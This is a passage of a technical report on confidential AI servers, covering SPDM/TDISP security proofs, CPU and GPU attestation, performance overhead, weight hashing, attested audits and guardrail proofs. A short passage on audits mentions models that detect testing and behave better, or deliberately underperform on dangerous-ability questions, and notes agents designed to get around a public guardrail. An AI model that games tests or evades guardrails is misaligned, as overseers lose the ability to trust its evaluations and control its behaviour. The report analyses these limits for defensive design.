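1. The hypervisor configures the interface and offers it to the virtual machine.
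2. The security manager sets up the SPDM session and the IDE keys, then asks the GPU to lock the interface. The GPU freezes its settings and returns a nonce.
3. The virtual machine examines the GPU's certificates and measurements, together with a report on the locked interface. It can also send the evidence to an outside verifier.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the security manager sends a start request that contains the nonce. The interface enters RUN, and the GPU can use the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it.
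5. When the work ends, the security manager stops the interface. The GPU erases the customer's data before it unlocks.

The interface has to be locked before the virtual machine inspects its configuration. Otherwise the hypervisor could present a safe configuration, wait for the virtual machine to approve it and then change it. The nonce ties the start request to this particular lock. If the hypervisor unlocks and relocks the interface before the start request arrives, the GPU issues a new nonce and rejects a request containing the old one.

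Before an interface in ERROR can return to RUN, the security manager has to stop it, which erases the data, and the virtual machine has to inspect it again. This requirement makes attacks harder but also lets a hypervisor interrupt the work at any time by interfering with the settings.

TDISP also requires support in the processor, the GPU and their software. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, for instance, used SPDM before they could use TDISP.

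### Testing the protocol with mathematics

IDE and TDISP both depend on SPDM. If an attacker could defeat its authentication, the encryption keys might go to the wrong device, or a device might accept commands from the wrong requester. Three researchers at the German security institute CISPA have therefore tried to prove that the protocol works.

They used Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol, an attacker and a desired property, then searches for a proof that the property always holds or an attack that violates it. It may run out of time or memory before finding either. The attacker in these analyses can read, block, change and invent any message. The analyses assume that the cryptography is perfect, so the attacker cannot decrypt a message without the key.

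*Formal Analysis of SPDM*, the first study by Cremers, Dax and Naska, examined version 1.2. In SPDM, the two sides can start a session in one of three modes, using certificates, public keys stored beforehand in a secure place such as a factory, or a secret key they already share. The protocol was too complex for the researchers to analyse in one piece, so they modelled each mode separately and built a fourth model for device attestation. They proved the main security properties for all four.

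These proofs could not rule out attacks that mix modes, and real products may support several modes. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), by Cremers, Dax and Naska, therefore models all the main parts of SPDM together, with any number of devices and sessions. Its model has 71 rules describing what the participants can do, compared with 22 to 41 in the earlier models. The researchers expected the combination to be secure, though hard to prove secure, but Tamarin found a serious attack.

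A device that supported both certificates and shared secret keys did not properly check that a session ended in the mode in which it began. An attacker without any keys could exploit this to make the device treat them as the partner with whom it shared a secret key. The attacker would then know all the session's encryption keys. On a server, this might let the attacker pose as the management controller to a GPU.

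The flaw was in versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 of the standard, and the researchers also carried out the attack against DMTF's reference implementation. DMTF rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10. It affected only devices that accepted shared secret keys, and it deceived the responder about the requester. An attacker could not use it to pass off a fake GPU as genuine or to falsify a GPU's measurements, so the check described earlier remained sound.

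The correction is simple. The device records the mode in which a session starts and rejects any attempt to finish it in another. DMTF released a patch about two months after the researchers' report and changed the standard as well. With the correction in the model, Tamarin proved four properties:

- The requester can be sure which responder it is communicating with.
- Measurements arrive as that responder sent them.
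- When both sides authenticate, each is right about the other, in all three modes.
- The attacker does not learn the secret from which the session keys come.

These are strong results for a protocol of this size, but they have limits. The second property concerns only delivery, so if a GPU's firmware reports false measurements, SPDM will deliver them unchanged. Only the GPU's root of trust can prevent such false reports. The proofs also apply only to version 1.2 with the correction, not to what DMTF added in 1.3 and 1.4.

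Many analyses model each participant as a fixed series of steps, in which a session that starts in one mode can only continue in it. Cremers and colleagues point out that such a model would have hidden the attack, because it would have included the check that the standard lacked. They suggest that researchers re-examine earlier proofs about other large protocols, including Bluetooth and the system behind bank cards.

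They also found weaknesses that the correction does not address. Devices with little memory may reuse one stored copy of a partner's certificate for several connections and check its validity only when they first store it, so they could keep accepting it after it expires. SPDM also lets manufacturers add their own requests, and a badly designed one could undo most of the guarantees. A GPU maker that adds its own requests therefore cannot rely on the published proofs for its product.

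## How do the standards work together in a confidential AI server?

A confidential AI server combines a confidential virtual machine with a GPU that can protect its own memory and prove which firmware it runs. DMTF's SPDM connects the two, and the IETF's RATS architecture defines the roles for verifying them. Much of the rest is proprietary to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

### From boot to inference

Suppose the owner of a language model rents a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor that supports TDX. The owner has encrypted the weights and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.

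1. **Boot.** The hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine from the owner's disk image. Intel's TDX module measures the machine's initial contents, and later boot stages extend a set of registers much like a TPM's. The GPU starts separately and checks the signatures on its own firmware. Someone must also have switched it to confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset.
2. **CPU evidence.** The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine generates a key pair and requests a report that contains the machine's measurements and a hash of the nonce and the new public key. An Intel enclave on the same host signs the report, and Intel calls the result a quote.
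3. **SPDM session.** NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, acts as the SPDM requester, and a small processor on the GPU acts as the responder. They agree on a secret and derive from it the keys that will protect their traffic.
4. **GPU evidence.** The virtual machine passes a nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and start-up firmware (the VBIOS). Five certificates link the signing key to NVIDIA.
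5. **Appraisal.** The virtual machine sends both sets of evidence to a verifier. Intel (2026) describes how its own service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA. It then returns one signed token containing both results.
6. **Key release.** The virtual machine sends the token to the key server. If the token satisfies the owner's policy, the server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
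7. **Inference.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights, copies them to the GPU over an encrypted path and starts answering requests.

In the table, "proprietary" means that one company controls the design, even if it has published some of it.

| Step | Open standard | Proprietary part |
|---|---|---|
| Boot | TCG measured boot, if there is a virtual TPM | TDX module and its registers; GPU boot firmware |
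| CPU evidence | RATS roles | Format and signing of Intel's quote |
| SPDM session | DMTF's SPDM | What each derived key protects |
| GPU evidence | SPDM measurements; DICE certificate fields | Meaning of each measurement |
| Appraisal | RATS roles; IETF token formats | Intel's and NVIDIA's services and many of their claims |
| Key release | Standard formats for keys | Policy language and key server interface |
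| Inference | PCI Express; IDE and TDISP in newer designs | NVIDIA's encrypted transfers and its CUDA software |

GlobalPlatform's interfaces play no part in this exchange. A different accelerator could also need quite different work. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveyed 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that 43 supported only one type of accelerator and that most lacked something essential for correct attestation.

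### What the owner has to trust

The owner has to trust the processor, the GPU and all the software inside the virtual machine, including NVIDIA's driver. The hypervisor, the operator's administrators and the wiring between processor and GPU are outside the trust boundary.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the GPU's side works. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University therefore reconstructed it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its communication with an H100, then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had an AMD processor, but NVIDIA's design also works with Intel's. They identified four kinds of component that enforce the protection:

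- The **Foundation Security Processor** starts early and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor.
- The **GPU System Processor** manages the GPU and answers the driver's SPDM requests.
- The **Secure Processor**, or SEC2, checks and decrypts incoming commands and wipes memory after use.
- The **copy engines** move data between protected and unprotected memory. They decrypt it on the way in and encrypt it on the way out.

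The driver and these components use 44 keys, all derived from the secret agreed in the SPDM session. Thirty-two are for the copy engines, with different keys for each direction and for different kinds of software.

The weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU has to calculate with them. A firewall keeps the operator out. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether these values matter.

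Gu and colleagues also found some leaks in the communication between the driver and the GPU System Processor. The contents of commands were encrypted, but most of the information about the queue was not. An operator could follow the pattern of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The timing of certain transfers could also reveal their size. None of this exposes the weights directly. The researchers reported all of it to NVIDIA.

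Researchers could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU. They also could not establish which component produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names the Foundation Security Processor and NVIDIA's patents name SEC2. The discrepancy hardly matters for security, since the owner has to trust both components.

A more serious gap is in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, which handles the transfer of weights and prompts and is partly closed-source. The researchers intercepted its calls to an encryption library and found that it used the copy engines' keys, which suggests that it encrypts these transfers. But they rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown, so the owner has to rely on NVIDIA's word that the weights are protected in transit.

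### Bounce buffers and their cost

The processor stops the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory, and the GPU's firewall stops the processor from writing to its protected memory. The processor and GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory that the operator can also read.

To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into protected memory. Each side also keeps a counter that goes up with every transfer, so the GPU rejects old data if the operator sends it again.

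Calculation on the GPU is almost unaffected. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. But sustained transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Each transfer also needed about 330 microseconds of preparation, regardless of size, and transfers that normally overlap ran one at a time.

Earlier work on the H100 identified these transfers as an important source of delay, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). How much they slow a language model varies greatly. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested an H200, which is a Hopper GPU like the H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a B200, which is from the newer Blackwell generation, as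 is the B300. In the table, a batch is a group of requests that the GPU processes together.

| GPU | Model and workload | Throughput overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 63%, falling to 35% with larger batches | Schambach and colleagues |
| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, continuous text generation | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Language model inference | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard settings | Asad and Grunseid |
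| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, continuous text generation | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, continuous text generation | 25% | Yin and Wang |

The overhead depends mainly on how often data passes through the bounce buffer. A language model needs several small transfers for each generation step. With a small model or a small batch, each step is short, so the fixed delay from those transfers is a larger share of the total time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. This design adds more small transfers. The lightly loaded GPT-OSS-120B server had spare capacity, so the delays had little visible effect.

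Faster GPUs increase the relative overhead because they shorten the calculation but not the transfers. With the same model and workload, Yin and Wang measured a performance loss of about 10 percent on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26 percent on the B300.

Better software can recover much of this loss. By default vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, sends out the results of one step while preparing the next. In confidential mode the transfers cannot overlap, so trying to overlap them only wastes time. Turning this overlap off raised the B300's output with Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without protection. A redesigned loader cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4.

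These figures need some caution. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, so both teams have a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing is fast. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 results also come from single runs, but the large effects are still credible because their tests traced almost all the slowdown in one workload to a single type of small transfer.

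Designs based on TDISP remove the bounce buffer, because the GPU can use the virtual machine's private memory directly and IDE hardware does the encryption. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. But in May 2026, Yin and Wang wrote that the mainstream software did not yet support such designs.

### Two valid reports, two different machines

At the appraisal step, the verifier has one report from a genuine Intel processor and another from a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Neither report proves that the processor and GPU are in the same machine.

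Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs the owner's virtual machine but has a GPU with compromised firmware. Server B's GPU would pass every check. The operator sends the nonce to both servers, then submits the CPU report from A with the GPU report from B. Both reports are genuine and recent, but the weights would go to the compromised GPU in A. A shared nonce does not prevent this, because the operator can pass it to any device.

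Intel says the GPU can be on a local or a remote server, and that Intel's service has the two sets of evidence verified independently.

Software inside the virtual machine can prevent the operator from substituting a report from another GPU. It has an SPDM session with the GPU that will receive the weights, so it can check that the same GPU signed the report. The verifier can use the virtual machine's measurements to confirm that the software making this check is the approved version.

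Two IETF drafts from 2026 propose standard ways to describe such combinations. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) covers the evidence. An EAT, or Entity Attestation Token, is the IETF's general format for claims about a device. In the draft's example, a lead attester inside the virtual machine sends one nonce to the platform and every assigned device, collects their evidence and signs the whole collection.

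The collection can include the GPU's TDISP interface report, which is available only after the GPU has locked its settings. The operator cannot replace one device's evidence without invalidating the lead attester's signature. That signature is only as trustworthy as the software that made it, so the verifier still has to check the virtual machine's measurements.

The format also allows entries for older devices that cannot attest. These devices may supply little more than a vendor number and a device number, which an impostor could copy, so a verifier should not treat such an entry as proof of anything.

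*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers the result that the verifier returns. The draft, from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A single token gives separate results for the TDX hardware, the virtual machine and each GPU. An optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, reports as "true", "false" or "unknown" whether all of them are provably bound together. The relying party should release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted.

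This would make a key server's policy much simpler. However, the draft does not specify how the verifier should establish the binding, so two verifiers could both return "true" after quite different checks. It also assumes that nobody adds a GPU later and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly, which rules out many larger workloads. Both documents are individual proposals, not IETF standards.

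### Binding the evidence to the connection

The key server also has to verify that the virtual machine it checked is the one that will receive the key. An encrypted connection alone does not prove this, because the operator could put another computer in between, accept the key server's connection there and forward the nonce to the genuine virtual machine. The genuine machine's evidence would pass every check, and the key server would send the key to the operator's computer.

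This is why the virtual machine generates a key pair before it attests. TDX reserves 64 bytes in each report for data chosen by the virtual machine. An RSA public key is too long to fit, but a hash of it does:

report data = H(nonce || virtual machine's public key)

The virtual machine sends the full public key along with the report. The key server hashes the public key, checks that the result matches the hash in the report, and then uses the public key to encrypt the key for the weights. The operator can intercept the message but cannot decrypt it, because the private key stays inside the virtual machine. If the operator substitutes another public key, the hash no longer matches, and changing the hash in the report invalidates the report's signature.

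The same field could also tie in the GPU:

report data = H(nonce || virtual machine's public key || GPU's public key)

The CPU evidence would then identify one particular GPU. The virtual machine would have to contact the GPU and check its key before requesting the CPU evidence, so the SPDM session would come earlier than in the example.

Customers who send confidential prompts to the model need similar protection. Their software has to check that the evidence contains the key used for their connection. Otherwise, the prompts could reach a computer that nobody has attested.

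None of this helps if the operator can log in to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers, can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine, even after the machine has passed attestation. Their design therefore measures the individual AI application and releases keys only to that application. It also disables the operating system's functions for copying out memory. A model owner who uses a simpler design should at least make sure that the approved disk image does not allow remote administration.

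### Reference values and firmware updates

The reference values for this server must come from several organisations. Intel publishes the data for judging the TDX module and processor firmware, and NVIDIA publishes the values for its GPU driver and VBIOS. The owner has to calculate the values for its own operating system and inference software. The cloud provider may need to supply those for the virtual machine's firmware.

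NVIDIA distributes its values in Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which are signed lists of expected measurements. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report, downloads the two matching RIM files and checks their signatures. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the expected ones. The IETF is developing a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which would let a verifier handle values from different manufacturers in the same way.

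With CoRIM, the result for a component can be a match, a mismatch or no reference value. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample token in which two items have no reference value, one of them the GPU's fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip). The GPU's overall status is still "affirming", the draft's term for a positive result. The sample is only an illustration, but a real key server that checked only the overall status could miss such a gap.

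If the operator installs a new VBIOS, the GPU's measurements change and its report lists the new version. NVIDIA's verifier looks up the new RIM file, and the GPU passes if NVIDIA has published that file. If the owner's policy lists approved versions, the owner must add the new one before the update, or the key server will refuse the next request.

The owner should also remove the old version once every server has the new one, so the operator cannot revert to it. Intel's tokens include the driver and VBIOS versions, so a policy can reject old versions.

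A server can also become outdated without any change to it. If Intel fixes a flaw in its processors, a verifier with the latest data will mark unpatched machines as out of date. Kostal and colleagues' sample token lists the TDX platform as "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories against it, but the overall result is again "affirming". The owner has to decide whether that is good enough for its weights.

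The supply of reference values can also fail. If NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable, Intel's service normally issues no token, so a newly started server cannot get its key. Customers can check the GPU evidence with local software instead, but that software still gets RIM files and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### NIST's reference design

In May 2026 NIST published a draft reference design for key release, IR 8320E. Bartock and colleagues built it with Intel's software on an Azure virtual machine that is protected by TDX and has no GPU. The encrypted model is small and estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from eight values, such as age and blood glucose.

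1. The virtual machine generates an RSA key pair and sends Intel's verifier its quote and the public key.
2. The verifier returns a signed token that includes the public key.
3. The virtual machine forwards the token to a key broker, which acts as the relying party.
4. The broker compares the token with its policy, then requests the model's key from a separate key store. The key store applies a policy of its own.
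5. The broker encrypts the model's key with a temporary key, and encrypts the temporary key with the virtual machine's public key.
6. The virtual machine recovers both keys, decrypts the model, runs it on sample patient data and clears it from memory.

This is a useful, concrete version of the CPU half of the process. It binds the key to the virtual machine, and its separate policies let the owner refuse a request at either of two points. The appendices include the settings and commands needed to reproduce it.

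However, the sample policy is much weaker than the accompanying text describes. According to the text, the policy requires up-to-date processor firmware, but the printed policy turns that check off. It also lists no expected measurements, so it would accept a TDX virtual machine running any software, including a program written to copy the model. Anyone who adapts the design to protect valuable weights would have to turn on the firmware check, add measurements of the approved software and extend the policy to the GPU.

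## Can attestation show which model is running and how it behaves?

Attestation can show which weights a server loaded if a trusted program on the server hashes them and reports the result. It can also show that a model got a particular score on a particular test, but not how the model will behave on untested inputs.

A customer who sends questions to a rented AI server may want evidence for four separate claims.

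| Claim | Evidence needed | What the standards covered so far provide |
|---|---|---|
| This firmware booted | Hashes recorded at start-up | TPMs, DICE and SPDM all report them |
| This program loaded | A measurement of the virtual machine or application | Start-up contents, but later additions only if something measures them |
| These weights are in use | A hash of the weights | Room for a hash, but no rules about what to include in it |
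| This model has a certain property | A test result tied to the weights' hash | Almost nothing |

The standards only partly establish which program is running because software can fetch scripts and add-ons after it starts. Model weights are also usually loaded after startup, and the processor treats them like any other data. Intel's TDX will sign any 64 bytes the virtual machine supplies, so a program could load one model and report the hash of another. A verifier can trust a reported weight hash only if it knows which program calculated the hash and that the program hashes the weights it uses.

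### Measuring the weights

Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. The manifest can cover the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers the model can process) as well as the weights.

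OMS shows who published a model, but not which server is running it. To connect the two, a server could proceed as follows.

1. The measured program checks the publisher's signature on the manifest.
2. It reads each shard into protected memory, hashes it there and compares the result with the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest's hash into the attestation report, together with the nonce and its public key:

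report data = H(nonce || public key || H(manifest))

The program has to hash the copy in protected memory, because the operator could swap a file on disk between reads.

A tree of hashes, or Merkle tree, is an alternative to a flat list. Suppose a model has 320 billion weights of two bytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, split into 128 shards of 5 gigabytes. The program hashes each shard, then joins the 128 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 64 hashes. It repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. With SHA-256 the root is 32 bytes long, and changing any weight changes it.

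If the developer alters one shard, the program has to rehash only those 5 gigabytes and recompute the seven hashes between that shard and the root. To prove that a shard belongs to the model, the program supplies the seven hashes neighbouring that path, totalling 224 bytes. A flat list would require all 128 hashes, or 4,096 bytes.

This saving hardly matters for a 640-gigabyte model. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) concedes that a signed flat list would locate a single change equally well. The tree is more useful when the chunks are smaller. If the developer divided the same model into one-megabyte chunks, the flat list would be about 20 megabytes, but the proof for one chunk would need only 20 hashes.

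Time is a bigger problem than space. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that hashing a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds. At that speed, hashing the invented model would take 19 minutes. Hashing several shards in parallel would help if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU instead. This should be faster, and it removes the gap between checking the weights on the processor and using them on the GPU. But the paper lists hardware evidence that the GPU did the check correctly as a future feature, which depends on Intel's TDX Connect.

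Publishers have started to sign their models, but servers don't necessarily check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with OMS, but that enforcement on the servers that download them is still manual.

### What a weight hash leaves out

Two servers with identical weights can give very different answers, because a deployed model has many other parts.

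| Component | How it can change the answers | What a server could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that can, for example, undo safety training | The adapter file |
| System prompt | Gives the model the operator's standing instructions | The text |
| Tokenizer | Converts the same text into different numbers | The tokenizer file |
| Tools | Supply search results, or let the model run code and send messages | The list of tools and a record of calls |
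| Sampling settings | Determine how often the model picks less likely words | The settings |
| Inference software | Can edit a prompt or an answer, or switch to another model | The program |

Adapters are the easiest of these to overlook because a developer can fine-tune a model by training an adapter without changing the original weights. The hash of the original file then still matches, even though the model behaves differently.

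Chantasantitam and colleagues' system hashes the tokenizer, the prompt, the answer and the earlier conversation separately from the weights, and also hashes any adapter used as an input to fine-tuning. Its record of an answer has no entry for sampling settings, so a verifier would have to find them in the measured program. Spoczynski and Melara write that current systems cannot attest to a changing mix of models, adapters and prompt templates while letting a verifier check each part efficiently.

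Even if every component is hashed, a company may keep its system prompt secret and publish only the hash. Customers could then tell when the prompt changed, but not whether it contained an instruction to recommend the company's own products.

A hash also doesn't show how similar two models are, so a test result for the original doesn't carry over to a compressed copy unless somebody attests that the copy was made from the original.

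### Signing a test result

Property attestation ties a statement about a model to its hash. A program in a TEE loads the model, runs a test and obtains a signature from the hardware:

attestation = Sign(hardware key, program measurement || H(weights) || H(test code) || H(test data) || score)

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed such a system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

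1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The TEE creates a key pair and attests to its public key. The developer uses this key to send the encrypted weights, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the model or the test from altering the result.
4. It publishes the score in a public log with the hashes of the model and the test.
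5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the loaded weights have the audited hash, and refuses to continue if they don't. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

The last step stops a developer from submitting a well-behaved model for the audit and then serving a different one.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolated virtual machines. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. They used 500 prompts each to test general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. The table compares the prototype with ordinary machines.

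| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 processor cores, no enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 processor cores, no enclave, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the four-core machine without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU that supports confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

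All three processor set-ups ran the same compressed model, but their scores ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. A signature proves that one run scored 51.4 percent, but another run could easily differ by a few points. A regulator that set a pass mark of 50 percent would need to specify the number of questions and runs, or a developer could repeat the audit until the model passed.

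The design also lets a developer have a compressed copy audited and then serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. Auditing the copy saves money, but in the prototype the full model scored more than seven points higher than the copy, partly because of other differences in the set-up. A compressed copy could be safer or less safe than the original.

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor. Here the vendor is Amazon, which also operates the cloud, so a customer who distrusts the operator gains less than they would if a separate company made the chips. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would make the score more credible, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the weights and test questions. Users could still extract information about the model through their prompts.

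Hardware cannot make a poor test reliable. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities. The signed score would still accurately record the test result, and customers might trust it more than they should.

### Property cards and training records

Developers often publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training, accuracy and limitations, but readers have to trust the developer's claims. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) produces model cards from attested results. Separate Intel SGX enclaves examine the training data, train the model, test it and produce its answers. Each enclave signs hashes of its inputs and outputs.

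A customer can then link three attestations: one shows that a model was trained on a certain dataset, another gives the model's accuracy, and a third shows that the model produced a particular answer. A trusted organisation can add an ordinary certificate for facts that no program can calculate, such as where the data came from.

The models in the experiments were tiny, with at most 15 million weights. Attestation added no more than 0.35 percent to the time needed to train or test a model, and up to about 2 percent to the time needed to describe a dataset. It added between 40 and 3,955 percent to the time needed to produce a single answer, because the hardware took about 30 milliseconds to sign, while the smallest model took less than one millisecond to load and run.

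Duddu and colleagues suggest having the hardware attest to a key once, after which software uses that key to sign each answer. This cut the overhead per answer to between 17 and 117 percent.

They also point out that attestation guarantees which computation ran, but not that it was correct. For example, if a developer trains a model with a method meant to protect privacy, the card can prove that the code ran, but the protection may not exist if the code has a bug.

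Chantasantitam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Laminator*, extended the idea to language models on a server with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Training data can be too large for protected memory, so the server has to fetch records from an untrusted disk as needed, often in random order. An ordinary hash of the sequence would depend on that order.

They therefore hash each record together with its position in the dataset, treat the results as numbers and multiply them:

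dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × … , reduced modulo a large prime

For example, suppose three records have the hashes 5, 11 and 20, and the prime is 97. Their product is 1,100, which leaves a remainder of 33 in whatever order the server reads them. If the operator replaces the second record and its hash becomes 12, the remainder is 36. Swapping two records on the disk also changes the result, because each hash includes the record's position.

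The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. When the data was on disk, this and the other measurements took about 6 percent of the total time for training a small model and at most 2.3 percent for fine-tuning larger ones. The share was 42.5 percent for a simple statistical description of a dataset.

For inference, the time attestation adds depends on how often the server hashes the weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, one attested answer took 43 seconds instead of 15. In a 50-question conversation, the server hashed the weights only once, and the total time was 256 seconds instead of 227.

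Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, the program that found the flaw in SPDM, to prove that a dishonest operator cannot forge or replay these attestations. Their proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, and they excluded physical attacks.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A customer may care less about a model's test scores than about whether a safety filter checked a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, let a developer prove this without revealing how its AI agent works. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or sending messages.)

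The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a measured program that controls everything entering and leaving the agent. The private agent loads after the measurement, so the measurement doesn't include it. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The customer calculates the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the signed one.

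The researchers tried this on AWS with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails, one that classifies unsafe content and one that checks facts. They altered the guardrail's code, the attestation and the answer in turn, and verification detected every change. The guardrails and the agent took 25 to 38 percent longer with a TEE than without one, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

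However, the content guardrail missed 46 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. The code is also public, so a malicious developer can study it and design an agent that gets around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

The prototype also called all its models over the internet, including the one that classifies unsafe content. The attestation gave good evidence about the program and could show which service it contacted, but not which weights that service used. A signed model file gives a customer evidence about the weights, but not about the program that uses them.

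### Hashes, audits and public logs

A customer can use a matching hash to confirm that a cloud operator is running the same inference software as yesterday, but the hash doesn't show whether that software saves a copy of every prompt.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (May 2026) argues that a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit". It gives the example of a government that forces a cloud provider to install compromised software. If the provider is also the only source of reference values, it can approve the compromised software's hash.

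Nobody can audit every program, so the group suggests two ways to share the work. A software vendor can pay for one audit that all its customers rely on, or it can publish its software so anyone can inspect it, and record each version in a transparency log.

A transparency log is a public list that its owner can add entries to but cannot secretly remove them from. The entries are typically hashed into the same kind of tree as a model's shards. Anyone who has saved an old root can ask for proof that the current log still contains all the earlier entries. The owner could try to show different lists to different people, so observers also need to compare the roots they receive.

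Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device, and it uses such a log to protect people's data. Apple records the measurement of every production software build in the public log and publishes the builds for researchers to examine. Before sending a request, the device asks for a server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged build can read it. Schnabl and colleagues compare their audit system to Apple's because outsiders can inspect the exact software in both.

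The log makes it much harder for Apple to run a special build to surveil one person, because that person's device won't use a build that isn't in the log, and researchers may notice one that is.

But suppose Apple logs a build with a bug that writes prompts to disk. Devices will accept the build because its measurement is in the log. A researcher may find the bug a month later, and the log will show that Apple released that build, but the prompts will already be on the disk. As the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges, a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. It also does not show that the model's answers are accurate or that the model has no hidden behaviour.

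Customers also have to trust Apple to design the chips, write the software and run the service. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the hardware vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies. More cloud providers now make their own chips, so this separation is becoming less common.

### TRACE: a signed record of what an agent did

An agent can move money or delete files, so it needs a broader record than a chatbot does. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many large open-source projects, accepted a specification for such records called Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE). The company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation.

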